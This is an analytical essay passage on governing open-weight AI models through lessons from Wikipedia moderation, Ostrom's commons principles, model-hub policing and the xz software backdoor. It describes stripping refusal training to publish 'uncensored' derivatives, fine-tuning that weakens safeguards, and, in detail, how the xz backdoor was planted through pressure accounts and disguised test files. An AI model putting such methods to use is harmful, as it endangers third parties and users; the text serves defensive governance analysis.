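# Peer-production governance and the stewardship of open-weight AI models

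## Peer production, commons and open-weight models

Peer production is a way of making a shared resource through many contributors who pick their own tasks, without relying mainly on wages or orders. Volunteers write Wikipedia this way. Programmers, some of them paid by companies, use it to build Debian, a free operating system, and the Linux kernel, the core program on which Debian runs. These projects take work from strangers, and they face vandals, factions that want control, and attackers who try to slip flaws into software that millions of people install. Over two or three decades, their communities have built defences including page histories, code review, bans, and the right to leave with a copy of everything and start again.

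An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download. The weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines, study it and change it, much as a programmer can with free software. It is uncertain whether the defences that protect Wikipedia and Linux would also protect a shared model, because such a model differs in two ways. Nobody can recall it once people have downloaded it, and even when it works exactly as its makers intended, it can still help someone injure people who never used it.

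The matter has practical importance because downloadable models are no longer weak. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) is for developers whose open models approach or match the best available in areas such as cyberattack and biology. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases such models. Tse, Galeev and colleagues credit open weights with letting organisations keep sensitive data on their own premises, security teams adapt a model to their own systems, and speakers of neglected languages fine-tune one for themselves. They also point out that developers can no longer monitor a model once they release it.

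### Modular work, small pieces, cheap integration

The first economists to study free software asked why anyone would write it unpaid. The legal scholar Yochai Benkler, in *Coase's Penguin, or, Linux and the Nature of the Firm*, treated this as the easier half of the problem. If a project can draw on 15,000 or 30,000 people instead of a few dozen, each of them can contribute very little, and small rewards are enough, such as the pleasure of making something, a reputation, or a skill that an employer will later pay for. Benkler also argued that people know their own talents and spare hours better than managers do or prices can reflect, so a project that lets them choose their tasks matches people to work better. In his account, the limits on peer production are how well the work divides into parts, how small the parts are, and how much effort it takes to put them together, rather than the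 total cost or complexity of the project.

Benkler defines modularity and granularity in *The Economics of Social Production*, a chapter of his 2006 book *The Wealth of Networks*. Modularity is the extent to which people can make the components independently before anyone assembles them. Granularity is the size of a component in time and effort, and the size of the smallest useful contribution determines how many people could take part. Rating a comment on the discussion site Slashdot took about five minutes and fixing a bug in a free program took hours, so Slashdot could draw on far more people. NASA's "clickworkers" experiment was modular and fine-grained, and it needed little human coordination. The agency cut maps of Mars into small segments, and tens of thousands of volunteers marked the craters. Software did most of the coordinating, with one part-time engineer in charge and two scientists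 advising.

Peer production of textbooks went badly. By mid-2005, very few of the books on Wikibooks, a sister project of Wikipedia, were even partly usable, and one person had written most of each usable book. A South African project for school science texts did better under closer management, but state guidelines required its chapters to be far more cohesive than encyclopedia articles need to be. Volunteers therefore had to write larger pieces for their work to be useful, and many never finished them.

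Integration requires some authority, because a person or procedure has to keep out careless and malicious work. Benkler lists the options as peer review, averaging many people's answers to the same question, and review by a hierarchy, as when Linus Torvalds and his lieutenants decide what enters the Linux kernel. People who hold this authority are maintainers, and the version they guard, such as the live Wikipedia page or the official kernel source, is the reference copy. Maintainers have less power than managers in a firm. Torvalds can refuse a change, but he cannot stop anyone from publishing a kernel that includes it, so he has to persuade people.

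Peer production also depended on contributors owning their equipment, which Benkler could largely take for granted at the time. He called it a "felicitous happenstance" that freestanding computers were cheaper to build than giant central machines renting out services to simple terminals. He expected peer production to last as long as ownership of computing stayed widespread.

### A commons has rules

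Peer production concerns how people make a resource, and a separate, older literature covers how they look after it. A commons is a resource governed by rules that its community makes and enforces. Under open access, anyone may take from the resource and no community governs it. (Benkler and other lawyers often use "commons" for both.) The biologist Garrett Hardin did not distinguish the two in his 1968 essay on the "tragedy of the commons". On his pasture, each herder gets the whole benefit of adding an animal but bears only a fraction of the damage, so the herders ruin the grass unless a government or a private owner steps in. Hardin's pasture was "open to all", as Hess and Ostrom (2003) point out in *Ideas, Artifacts, and Facilities*, but he wrote as if every shared pasture were.

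Many developing countries nationalised forests and fisheries that local people had long managed. The villagers' own limits on use lost their legal standing, and the governments rarely had the money or staff to enforce new ones. Resources that had been managed as commons became open access in practice, usually with worse results.

Elinor Ostrom, the political scientist of that pair, received a Nobel Memorial Prize for her work on such arrangements. She first looked for specific rules that separated lasting commons from failed ones. Her team's case files held too many: 27 different rules about who may enter, 112 about who may do what. Ostrom, in *Polycentric Governance of Complex Economic Systems*, her Nobel lecture as published in 2010, recalls giving up that search and moving one level higher, to regularities that long-lived systems shared and failures lacked. In their updated wording the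 eight "design principles" come to this:

1. Clear boundaries separate users from non-users, and the resource from its surroundings.
2. Rules on taking and contributing fit local conditions, and people bear costs in proportion to what they gain.
3. Most people whom the rules affect can take part in changing them.
4. Users, or monitors who answer to them, watch both one another's conduct and the state of the resource.
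5. Sanctions start very low and grow for those who keep breaking the rules.
6. People can settle disputes quickly, cheaply and close to home.
7. The government recognises the users' right to make their own rules.
8. Where the resource belongs to a larger system, governance works in several nested layers.

Michael Cox and two colleagues reviewed more than 100 studies that had tested the principles. Two-thirds of the studies confirmed that robust systems mostly followed the principles and failed systems did not. This is respectable evidence for the principles in canals, forests and fisheries, but it is a correlation across cases, so it cannot show that adopting them would rescue a failing commons.

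Experiments offer some evidence for the value of rules that people make for themselves. Ostrom and her colleagues gave groups of eight subjects tokens to invest in a shared resource whose returns fell when they overused it. Groups that could not communicate did worse than game theory predicts. Groups that talked and then chose to set up their own fines earned 90 percent of the best possible return. In Colombian villages, other researchers imposed the ideal limit on harvesting from a simulated forest and backed it with a one-in-sixteen chance of inspection. Villagers under this rule took more than those who had only talked to one another.

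### When copying uses nothing up

Economists call a resource subtractable when one person's use leaves less for others. Grass in a pasture is subtractable, but an encyclopedia article or a file of model weights is not, because any number of people can copy it. Hess and Ostrom therefore class common knowledge as a public good, like sunsets, but group libraries with irrigation systems, which are subtractable. Their 2007 book, *Understanding Knowledge as a Commons*, builds on this distinction. Peter Levine, who wrote one of its chapters, reports that they divide knowledge into ideas, artifacts such as articles and databases, and facilities such as libraries and computers.

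Ideas can be shared without being used up, but maintaining them takes limited labour and equipment. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Eduardo Garrido-Merchán, 2026) applies this point to AI. Copying a dataset does not diminish it, but curating, documenting and hosting it, and defending its licence, all draw on those limited resources.

Benkler reached a compatible view through a different argument. He argued that shared information poses only a problem of provision, not one of allocation. A million people can use a free program without contributing and do it no harm, and their use may even raise the reputation of those who wrote it. The danger is that contributors will stop if someone appropriates the joint product or bad work spoils it.

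Some writers doubt that the older theory applies here. Rufus Pollock, in *The Knowledge Commons is Different*, finds the analogy worth drawing but insists that the two kinds of commons differ fundamentally. Sustaining Knowledge Commons' *Open access versus the commons* cautions that nobody knows how well principles from fisheries and water systems work for resources that can be reused without limit. The doubt is fair, but it applies less to Wikipedia and Linux than one might expect, because of what their communities govern. Ostrom splits ownership into several rights, including the rights to take from a resource, to manage it and to decide who else may do either. Anyone may take as much as they like from Wikipedia. The community's rules cover who may alter the reference copy and how, and they protect readers' trust in that copy and the time of the people who check it, both of which are scarce.

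### How a model is made and how it spreads

A large open-weight model usually begins with one developer. In *If open source is to win, it must go public*, Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) describe training runs that occupy thousands of graphics processors for weeks or months and need massive datasets and a strong engineering team. The developer then fine-tunes the model, training it further on a smaller dataset so that it follows instructions, uses tools and declines some requests. The data and methods for this stage often stay private even when the weights are released. Tan and colleagues note some progress in spreading training over many sites. But for now, the most capable models come from something close to the giant central machines whose passing Benkler welcomed.

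Training also fits his other conditions poorly. A programmer can write one function and submit it, but the examples in a training set act together on the same weights, so a contributor cannot normally hand in a finished piece of the network for a maintainer to read and accept. Choksi, Mandel and Benthall (2025) write in *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models* that people can trace a line of code to its author and argue about it, while a trained model hides the individual choices that went into it. The work around a model is much easier to divide into small pieces. Volunteers can record speech for a dataset, write test questions or report failures.

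After training a model, the developer uploads its weights to a model hub, a site that hosts models for download. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) counted 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest hub. About two-thirds had a model card, the page that documents a model's uses, performance and risks. Users either download the weights and run the model themselves or pay a company that hosts it, because a large model needs expensive processors even to run.

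A model made by modifying another is called a derivative. Derivatives include fine-tunes; quantizations, which store the weights at lower numerical precision so that the model fits on a smaller machine; adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to the original; and merges of two or more models. Laufer and colleagues trace the modest family of IBM's language model Granite 3.1, which had 146 derivatives over five generations. Eighteen were made directly from IBM's original, five of them fine-tunes and thirteen quantizations, and only two of those eighteen had derivatives of their own. Across the hub, model cards get shorter in later generations and rely more on templates and automatically generated text.

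Laufer and colleagues call Hugging Face a leading platform for peer production, but Choksi and colleagues are more sceptical. They collected 1,122,334 models published on the site between May 2022 and December 2024 and found that only 8.5 percent had received any comment or proposed change. A few models kept lasting communities, but most fell out of use quickly, and developers rarely updated what they had released. Choksi and colleagues conclude that people on the site mostly consume models and seldom build them together. They note that model developers also talk on GitHub, Discord and Reddit, which the 8.5 percent figure does not count. Many public code repositories are also just as inactive.

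Both descriptions can be true because the two teams measured different things. Contributors to the hub produce a great deal, mostly by branching off existing models. An edit to a Wikipedia article changes the page that everyone reads, whereas someone who fine-tunes Granite publishes a new model and leaves IBM's unchanged. Merging two branches also produces another model. Contributions therefore accumulate without improving or damaging a common original, so a defence designed to protect that original is less needed.

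### Degrees of openness

AI models range from closed to fully open. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and sells or gives access through an interface. In a gated release, which is more open, approved parties get the weights under contract. Open-weight models are more open still, but usually come without the training data or training code. Fully open models include both. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, issued a definition of open-source AI in October 2024. It requires that people be free to use, study, modify and share a system for any purpose, and that they have what they need to modify it, including sufficient information about the training data.

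Choksi and colleagues distinguish openness of use from openness of process. In ordinary software the two go together, since anyone who has the source code can read how the program works. Weights cannot be read this way, so a developer can grant generous rights of use while revealing little about how it made the model. Users therefore learn less from a model's licence than from a software licence. The permissive Apache 2.0 licence covers Pythia and OLMo, research models that count as open under the definition, but also Grok and Mixtral, which do not. The more open models have not been the more popular ones either. Tan and colleagues report that in late May 2025 one Llama model from Meta had about 6 million monthly downloads on Hugging Face, compared with 900,000 for Pythia and 29,000 for a version of OLMo.

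Even full openness does not settle who makes decisions about a model. Garrido-Merchán calls an open-weight release "genuine open access" but not yet a commons, because it does not establish who governs the data, computing power and documentation behind the model. In a commons, a defined community would set the rules for access, contribution and benefit. The closest example he finds is BLOOM, a multilingual model with 176 billion parameters that an open scientific collaboration trained on a public supercomputer.

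He wants collective governance of every layer, down to energy. Linux would struggle to meet that standard, since its community has no say over the chips its members work on. A looser test would require only that some community decide what goes into the reference copy. Linux and Wikipedia pass that test easily, but a typical open-weight model still fails because its developer alone decides what the next official version contains, or whether there will be one. His distinction therefore holds even if his full list is too demanding.

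### Five conditions for testing a defence

Neither Benkler nor Ostrom set out to judge whether a particular defence, such as restoring the last good version of a page, would survive a move from an encyclopedia to a model. The yardstick for the sections that follow is therefore a separate one, though it borrows from both. The defences of peer production work best where:

1. most people use one reference copy;
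2. changes to that copy are visible;
3. the community can undo bad changes cheaply;
4. it can exclude offenders;
5. harm falls mainly on the resource and its users.

Wikipedia comes close on all five. Nearly all readers use the live page, so they see corrections made there. The page history shows each edit, editors can quickly restore an earlier version, and administrators can block accounts. A false sentence mostly hurts the encyclopedia and its readers, although an article can also libel someone who has never read it. Linux fits less closely because companies and volunteers distribute many versions of the kernel, and a fix to the official source helps users only once it reaches their machines.

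The first condition matters most because the next three depend on it. Watching, repairing and banning all happen at the reference copy, and they become less effective as people move to copies that nobody watches. With models, that movement starts at the first download, and Tse and colleagues observe that it cannot be reversed, since a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. The fifth condition is separate and relates to Ostrom's third principle. A community harmed by its own lax rules has a reason to tighten them and the standing to do so, while outsiders harmed by those rules have the same reason but no standing.

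All five conditions are matters of degree, and how well each one holds can depend on what it is applied to. A hub can log every change to a model's official page and suspend an uploader within minutes, so the second and fourth conditions may hold quite well there. These measures don't cover copies on people's own disks.

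## Detecting and reversing vandalism

With few exceptions, anyone can edit a Wikipedia article, and the new version goes live without prior review, as Song, Yoo and colleagues (2026) note in *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model*, a study of Korean Wikipedia. Someone who adds an invented crime to a politician's biography publishes it as soon as they press save. The harm depends on how soon anyone notices and how easily they can reverse the edit.

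### From bad edit to block

Every Wikipedia edit goes straight into a public log. Priedhorsky, Chen and colleagues (2007), in *Creating, Destroying, and Restoring Value in Wikipedia*, describe a "recent changes" page and a chat channel that showed every edit to every article, and watch lists that helped editors follow the articles they cared about. The log had many potential readers, since well over 10,000 people had each made more than 100 edits by mid-2006.

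Nobody can read all edits with equal care, so software helps sort them. One scoring service, ORES, used machine learning to predict the quality of edits and articles. According to Song and colleagues, its designers deliberately let editors inspect the scores, dispute them and put them to new uses.

Bots revert the worst edits, restoring an earlier version of the page, before any person looks. The first vandal-fighting bot dates from 2006, when a group of users was inserting the cartoon character Squidward into articles across Wikipedia. An administrator known as Tawker wrote a program that looked for telltale patterns of text. ClueBot NG, a later and much busier bot, uses machine learning instead. *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues, 2012) credits it with more than 40,000 reverts a month, at a median of five seconds after the edit, but notes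 that fully automatic tools catch only the most blatant vandalism. Administrators can switch ClueBot NG off by changing a single page to "False", according to Wikipedia's *User:ClueBot NG* page.

One good reason to confine a bot to blatant cases is that even a low error rate would undo many sound edits. Priedhorsky and colleagues observed about 280,000 edits a day in 2007 and found damage in about 5 percent of the versions saved up to late 2006. On those figures, about 266,000 edits a day were sound, and a filter that wrongly rejected 1 percent of them would have undone about 2,700 a day.

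Volunteers handle the vandalism that bots miss, using tools that speed up the work. Huggle, a separate program, shows them suspect edits as before-and-after comparisons, which they approve or reject with one click. Twinkle adds buttons to Wikipedia's own pages that let an editor remove all of someone's latest changes to an article and send that person a prewritten warning.

Reverting vandalism takes little work, often less than the vandalism did, because Wikipedia keeps every version of a page. An editor only has to find the last good version, not work out what the vandal changed. In earlier research that Priedhorsky and colleagues cite, 94 percent of identifiable reverts restored an old text exactly.

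Sanctions follow the pattern that Ostrom found in long-lived commons, starting mild and becoming harsher for people who persist. The first warning is gentle, in case the edit was a mistake or a test, and later ones are sterner. Someone who carries on after a final warning can expect an administrator to block their account or internet address, often for a day or so at first, although an account used only for vandalism may be blocked permanently. Vandals can come back under new names, but each return takes some effort, and all their edits still pass through Wikipedia's servers, where the same log records them and the same bots check them.

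Administrators can protect an article that is repeatedly vandalized by limiting editing to established accounts or, in bad cases, to administrators. Some Wikimedia projects also use Flagged Revisions, software that can hide new edits from readers until an experienced editor has reviewed them. Nearly 50 projects use it, according to a research request at the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that hosts Wikipedia. Experienced contributors supported the software, but the foundation stopped installing it on more wikis because staff suspected that it slowed growth in the number of new editors. The staff member who wrote the request knew of no solid data to support that decision.

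### How many readers see the damage

Page histories make it easy to measure how long vandalism lasts, but a false sentence on a page that nobody opens does little harm. Priedhorsky and colleagues therefore counted views of damaged pages. They studied September 2002 to October 2006, and for most of that period no usable view records existed, so they worked backwards. They took each article's traffic from a sample of one in ten server requests in April and May 2007 and scaled it to the earlier date:

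r(then) = r(now) × R(then)/R(now) × Z(now)/Z(then)

Here r is the article's view rate, R is the view rate of Wikipedia as a whole and Z is the number of articles. The first fraction lowers the estimate because Wikipedia used to have fewer readers, and the second raises it because those readers had fewer articles to choose from. For an article with 1,000 views a day in April 2007, the formula gives an estimate of 298 a day in June 2004. The method assumes that articles' relative popularity stays roughly the same, which is doubtful for anything in the news but reasonable over millions of pages.

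The researchers identified damage by looking for reverts whose comments mentioned vandalism or showed that an anti-vandalism tool had made them. They tested this rule on 676 reverted versions that three judges had classified by hand. The rule was right about 77 percent of the versions it marked as damaged, and it found 62 percent of all the damaged ones. Correcting for both errors would raise the count by about a quarter. The count excludes damage that no one had reverted by the end of the period.

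Within those limits, the results were fairly reassuring. Of an estimated 51 billion page views, 188 million (0.37 percent) showed a damaged page. The monthly share grew exponentially until June 2006, dropped sharply as anti-vandalism bots spread, and stood at 0.67 percent in October 2006. Incidents had not become longer since 2004, so the growth came mainly from more frequent damage. Editors repaired 42 percent of the 2.1 million incidents within a single view, so these had essentially no effect. But 11 percent lasted beyond 100 views, and 1,260 incidents lasted beyond 10,000. These long-lasting incidents raised the average to about 90 damaged views per incident.

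These numbers are two decades old and don't show today's odds. Their unevenness and the kind of damage that goes undetected probably matter more than the average. In a sample of 308 incidents, 53 percent involved nonsense, 28 percent something offensive and 20 percent misinformation. The three judges found misinformation the hardest to agree on. At least one of them saw some in 126 incidents, but all three did in only 28. A bot that spots obscenities in seconds is little help with a plausible lie. For months, for example, the journalist John Seigenthaler's biography falsely claimed that he had been involved in the assassination of President Kennedy.

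The reasoning behind these counts comes down to one line:

views exposed to damage = views per hour × hours until the revert

The worst case in the data began on 30 January 2006, when someone deleted the whole text of the article "Message", which was popular partly because Google listed it first for that word. The page stayed blank for 35 hours and was viewed 120,000 times, or about 3,400 times an hour. If ClueBot NG had reverted the deletion in five seconds, its later median time, the blank page would have had about five views. Deleting a whole page is among the easiest kinds of damage for software to recognise.

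The tens of thousands of people who saw the blank article may not have included a single editor, which would explain why they left it blank. Editors changed that page only about once every 19 days, and Priedhorsky and colleagues found essentially no correlation between how often people read an article and how often they edit it. A watch list could have helped, since it would have brought an editor to the page without relying on a passing reader.

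When a page is vandalized often, many readers can see the damage even if editors repair it quickly. In October 2006, 330,000 of the roughly 3.1 million views of the article "Wiki" showed a damaged page, although editors fixed most of the damage within minutes or hours. Blocks and page protection help such a page more than faster reverts do, because they reduce the number of incidents. Incomplete repairs also prolong the damage. In October 2005, a vandal replaced the introduction to an article on the actor Daniel Baldwin. Another editor removed the bogus text the next day but did not restore the original introduction, which was missing until February.

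### When the bot went down

Wikipedia's anti-vandalism bot, ClueBot NG, broke down four times in the first half of 2011, for days or weeks each time. In *When the Levee Breaks*, Geiger and Halfaker (2013) treated the outages as natural experiments and compared quality control with and without the bot. During the outages, the time to revert a bad edit almost doubled. A significantly smaller proportion of edits was reverted at first, but other editors and tools eventually reverted the bad edits that had been missed.

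The Signpost's *Recent research* (2013), a column in Wikipedia's community newspaper, summarised the full paper and explained the delay. The bot made the vast majority of its reverts within a minute of the edit, and no other tool could do that early work. Without the bot, people eventually repaired the same bad edits, but more slowly, so more readers saw them first. The number of extra readers is hard to estimate because the doubling refers to the median delay. Total exposure could have far more than doubled if a few bad edits lasted a long time on busy pages, or barely changed if people spotted those edits as fast as before.

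The comparison is fairly good even though an outage is not a randomised trial, because a bot's breakdowns probably have little to do with how much vandalism there is that week. It also suggests why a layered defence is worth having, since the bot is fast but catches a narrow range of vandalism, and patrollers are slower but can judge things that it misses.

### What the filters did to good newcomers

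The number of active editors on English Wikipedia peaked at 56,400 in March 2007 and then fell. Halfaker and colleagues suspected that the defences against vandals were also driving away people the project needed. They sampled 100 new accounts from each half-year between 2001 and 2011 and had raters judge each newcomer's first session of edits without seeing its date. The raters sorted newcomers into vandals, people acting in bad faith for fun, people who meant well but did poor work, and people who contributed valuable work. The study counted the last two groups as desirable.

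The share of newcomers who were desirable fell from 92.2 percent in early 2005 to 79.8 percent in early 2006 and then held fairly steady, so a decline in the quality of newcomers cannot explain the changes over the following year. Between early 2006 and early 2007, the proportion of desirable newcomers who had an edit reverted in their first session rose from 6.1 to 18.2 percent, and the proportion who kept editing for at least two months fell from 25.6 to 11.7 percent. In a regression on 1,708 desirable newcomers, those whose edits were reverted were less likely to stay. Their chance of staying was lower still if the person reverting them had used an automated tool, although this estimate was imprecise and only just statistically significant.

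Halfaker and colleagues conclude that the community's reaction to its own growth caused at least part of the decline. That seems right, but first-session reverts alone are unlikely to account for most of it. If the extra 12 percent of newcomers who were reverted would otherwise have stayed at the usual rate of about one in four, and all of them left instead, survival would have fallen by about 3 percentage points. It actually fell by 14. Reverts may have affected the keenest newcomers most, which would make the effect larger, and newcomers whose articles were deleted were also more likely to leave. The timing is evidence against blaming software in particular. Tools accounted for none of the reverts of desirable newcomers in 2006, and their share reached 40 percent only in 2010, well after the steepest drop.

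By custom, an editor who disagrees with a revert raises it on the article's talk page, and the person who made the revert answers. Halfaker and colleagues measured how often newcomers who raised a revert this way got a reply. Editors who had reverted by hand replied 56 percent of the time in 2010. Among those who had reverted with tools, Twinkle users averaged 53 percent and Huggle users 7 percent. Another 2,250 attempts, by 918 newcomers, were to start a discussion with an automated account, and none of the major bots could reply.

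The difference between Twinkle and Huggle suggests that fast tools don't necessarily make people curt, though the two may attract different volunteers. By mid-2008, 75 percent of new users received their first message from an algorithmic tool, and it was often a warning. Graduated sanctions are meant to let people learn from small mistakes, but they work less well if nobody is there to explain the mistake.

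### What counts as vandalism on a model hub

A stranger cannot overwrite someone else's published model but can release an altered version, as people did with IBM's Granite. Henderson, Klokmose and colleagues (2026), in *Social.Wiki*, call this remixing and point out that it spares people from having to agree on rules for a shared work. The drawback is that their effort is split across separate versions. On Scratch, a site where people share and adapt small programs, only 3 percent of remixes build on another remix, whereas the median Wikipedia article has been through 14 rounds of editing by different contributors.

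Vandals cannot alter someone else's model on a hub the way they can alter a Wikipedia article, unless they break into an account. The closest counterpart is uploading a harmful or mislabelled derivative of the model. This differs from Wikipedia vandalism in who is harmed and who has a reason to complain. Malicious files and hidden backdoors are a separate problem, closer to attacks on software supply chains.

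A harmful derivative may be labeled honestly, as when someone removes the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests and advertises the result as uncensored. Tse and colleagues point out that ordinary users don't need the skill to do this, because a professional team can do it once and publish a version that anyone can run. The people who download it get what they wanted, and any harm falls on others.

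A mislabelled derivative misleads the person who downloads it, much as a vandalised article misleads its reader. The uploader need not be malicious. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on harmless, widely used datasets unintentionally weakened a model's safeguards. Someone who adapts a model to summarise legal documents may publish it believing that it still refuses what the original refused. Tse and colleagues also report that people who upload derivatives of a restricted model do not reliably carry over its restrictions on use, so a derivative's page can look more permissive than the original terms allow.

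### Policing the listings

Tse and colleagues count the platforms that distribute models among the main places where anyone can still control a model after its release. A platform's operator has some equivalent of most of Wikipedia's tools. It can take reports from users, test uploads, require labels, restrict who may download a model, remove it and suspend the uploader. How well these tools work depends on factors that Wikipedia's editors rarely have to consider.

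Reporting is a weaker safeguard on a model hub than editing is on Wikipedia. Anyone who notices a bad Wikipedia edit can usually fix it immediately, but on a hub only the uploader or the operator can change or take down a model, however many people complain. When a model's safeguards have been deliberately removed, the people most likely to find its page are those looking for such a model, and they have little reason to report it. Outsiders would have to search for these models, as Wikipedia's patrollers search for bad edits.

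Testing is expensive as well. A volunteer can judge many text edits in half a minute by comparing two versions, but comparing two sets of weights shows only that many numbers have changed. To learn how the model's behaviour has changed, the hub has to run it on test questions, which takes costly processors if the model is large. Even then, ordinary testing of inputs and outputs gives only a lower bound on a model's worst behaviour, as Tse and colleagues explain, so a model that passes may still be unsafe. A bot that checks weights in five seconds, as ClueBot does with text edits, is therefore unlikely, but a simpler filter could check a page's wording and files and send suspicious uploads for closer study.

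Some checks on labels look more practical. Researchers can infer which base model a derivative comes from, and others have proposed a searchable map of public repositories that would help detect derived models. A hub could use these methods to catch pages that name the wrong base model or none. Uploaders can defeat them with some effort, but those who mislabeled a model through carelessness won't try.

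Korean Wikipedia offers a useful precedent for labelling. Its community built WikiVault, which uses a language model to translate and draft articles and tags every resulting edit in the page history. Editors can therefore find and trace all of the tool's output, which helped when there began to be more of it than they could review. Song and colleagues list this traceability as one of three conditions that let the community adopt the tool on its own terms. Because the software applies the tag, editors don't have to rely on contributors to disclose their use of the tool. Model cards mostly do rely on contributors' disclosure, and they give less information with each generation of derivatives. A model hub would come closer to the Wikipedia tag if it generated its own label showing the inferred parent model and the results of a standard safety test.

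Gating is the hub's version of page protection, but it restricts who can download a model instead of who can edit a page. The operator or developer requires people to identify themselves or apply before downloading. This keeps out casual users and leaves a record of who downloaded the model. However, if one approved user shares the file, others can get it without these checks.

Graduated sanctions carry over fairly well to uploaders. A hub can first ask for a corrected model card, then add a warning label or hide the model from search, and reserve removal and suspension for people who persist or whose uploads are plainly dangerous. Wikipedia's experience with newcomers is a reason to take the early steps seriously. Fine-tuning can weaken safeguards by accident, so an automatic filter would flag many well-meaning developers, and deleting their work with a form letter would teach them little.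 But gradual escalation is suitable only when an offence, such as a missing licence notice, does little harm while the offender learns. If a model gives competent help with a biological weapon, the hub should take it down before discussing it with the uploader.

### What a removal reaches

The exposure formula also applies to a hub, with downloads in place of views. Suppose a harmful derivative attracts 50 downloads an hour. People will have downloaded 2,400 copies if the operator removes it after 48 hours, but only 50 if the operator removes it after one hour. Fast moderation is therefore worth paying for, and the lesson of the ClueBot outages applies to hubs in this respect.

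A revert on Wikipedia ends the exposure, since anyone who opens the page again gets the repaired text. Removing a model from a hub, however, only stops new downloads from that page. If each of the 2,400 downloaded copies answers 20 requests a day, together they answer 48,000 a day, and the hub cannot reduce that number. Anyone with a copy can also upload it again under a new name or on another hub. The same limit applies when a developer withdraws its own release after people have downloaded it.

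Download counts can also be a misleading measure of harm. On Wikipedia, it is reasonable to assume that ten times as many damaged views do roughly ten times the damage. But if a model can help someone attack a hospital's computers, most downloads may do no harm while a single one does a great deal. People who intend harm are likely to be more determined than other users, and may find the file in the first hour or know where to look after it is removed. Cutting the number of copies from 2,400 to 50 therefore helps, but it may reduce harm by much less than 98 percent.

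Henderson and colleagues built Social.Wiki, a collection of websites that any visitor can edit and that are moderated without deleting anything. Each edit creates a new version on a server of the editor's choosing, so no single owner can erase it. Visitors choose a policy, and their browser shows the version that the policy selects. The default policy borrows from Wikipedia and lets trusted editors protect a site, while another shows only one person's edits. Bad versions still exist, but visitors who choose a sensible policy seldom see them.

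A hub's search rankings, labels and removals have much the same effect on models. They steer people who want a sound model away from bad ones. This helps most people downloading a model to summarise documents, who don't want one that fails in ways its page doesn't mention. But these measures do little to stop people who want the bad version, since they can ignore the ranking just as a Social.Wiki visitor can pick a different policy.

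The hub has the best chance of repairing damage after download when the model was mislabelled, because the model's users have been misled and would generally want to know. The hub can write to users who had to identify themselves to get the file, explain the fault and point to a corrected version, although it cannot make them switch. It has no address for users who downloaded the file anonymously.

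## Checking contributions and securing the supply chain

Wikipedia publishes a stranger's edit immediately and repairs any damage afterwards. Software projects such as Linux and Debian mostly keep a stranger's change out of the reference copy until a maintainer accepts it. They have good reason to review changes first, because a malicious change can run on millions of machines before anyone reverts it, and its author will have tried to make it look ordinary.

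### From patch to installed program

A contributor proposes a change as a patch, which lists the lines to remove and the lines to add. A maintainer reads it, runs the project's tests, and accepts it, rejects it or asks for another version. Version-control software, usually Git, records who changed each line and when. People who send good patches for long enough may earn commit rights, which let them change the official repository directly. A project can also require a second person to approve every change. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2024) points out that the code-hosting site GitHub has a setting for this.

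A maintainer packs the source code for a release into an archive and signs it with a secret cryptographic key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key approved exactly this file. Distributions such as Debian download the archive, compile it into a runnable program, and send the result to users. Debian only lets developers do this if their keys are on its official list. Before a key is added, existing members meet the developer and check proof of identity.

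Compiled programs are very hard to read, so users normally have to trust whoever compiled them. Reproducible builds reduce the need for that trust by ensuring that the same source always produces the same file, bit for bit. Anyone can then compile the source and compare the result with the file the distribution ships. If the two differ, either the build process is faulty or someone has tampered with the program.

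Code review checks what enters the source, signatures help detect tampering with the archive on its way to the distribution, and reproducible builds help detect tampering during compilation. All three are much less effective if the attacker is a maintainer, as happened with the compression tool xz.

### Two years of good work

Package installers and the Linux kernel both use XZ Utils, a set of free compression tools. Lasse Collin had worked on it and its predecessor since 2005, and by 2022 he was maintaining it as an unpaid hobby. Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) dates the first patch from someone using the name Jia Tan to 29 October 2021. That patch was harmless, and the ones that followed apparently were too.

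In April 2022, other accounts began to complain that Tan's patches were waiting too long. "Jigar Kumar" and "Dennis Ens" pressed Collin to hand the project to someone else. Collin replied that long-term mental health issues had limited what he could do, and that Tan might take on a bigger role. The journalist Brian Krebs later observed that many of the email addresses involved appeared nowhere else on the internet, even in leaked data. Cox thinks the accounts were probably fakes, created to push Collin into giving Tan more control.

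By the end of 2022, Tan could change the repository directly, and in March 2023 Tan published a first release. "Hans Jansen", another name with no other trace online, then contributed a speed improvement that the backdoor would later use to start. Google's OSS-Fuzz, a service that looks for programming errors in important open-source projects, could not test this feature properly, and Tan asked the OSS-Fuzz project to exclude it. According to Lins and colleagues, a bot marked the request as ready to merge because Tan was a recognised xz maintainer, and it went through quickly. The trust Tan had earned in xz therefore weakened a check in OSS-Fuzz.

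### A backdoor in two pieces

On 23 February 2024, Tan added some compressed files that looked like test data. Compression programs are tested on odd and damaged files, which nobody expects to be able to read. Two of the files contained the disguised backdoor, but they did nothing by themselves. The script that unpacked them during compilation was only in the release archive, which Tan published the next day as version 5.6.0. The script attracted no attention because release archives often contain generated files that are missing from the repository.

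The script acted only when a common type of Linux machine was building a package in the Debian or Red Hat format. It then put the backdoor into liblzma, the xz library that other programs load. OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to servers remotely, loads liblzma only as a side effect of changes made by Debian, Fedora and several other distributions. The backdoor took over part of OpenSSH's login check, so anyone with a particular secret key could run commands on a server without logging in.

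### Half a second

Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, noticed that logins to some Debian machines were using a lot of processor time. He had also seen unexplained errors from Valgrind, a tool that checks how programs use memory. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, the message that disclosed the attack, Freund (2024) shows a failed login taking 0.8 seconds, up from 0.3. He traced the delay to liblzma and at first suspected that someone had tampered with Debian's copy, but then he found the backdoor in the official release.

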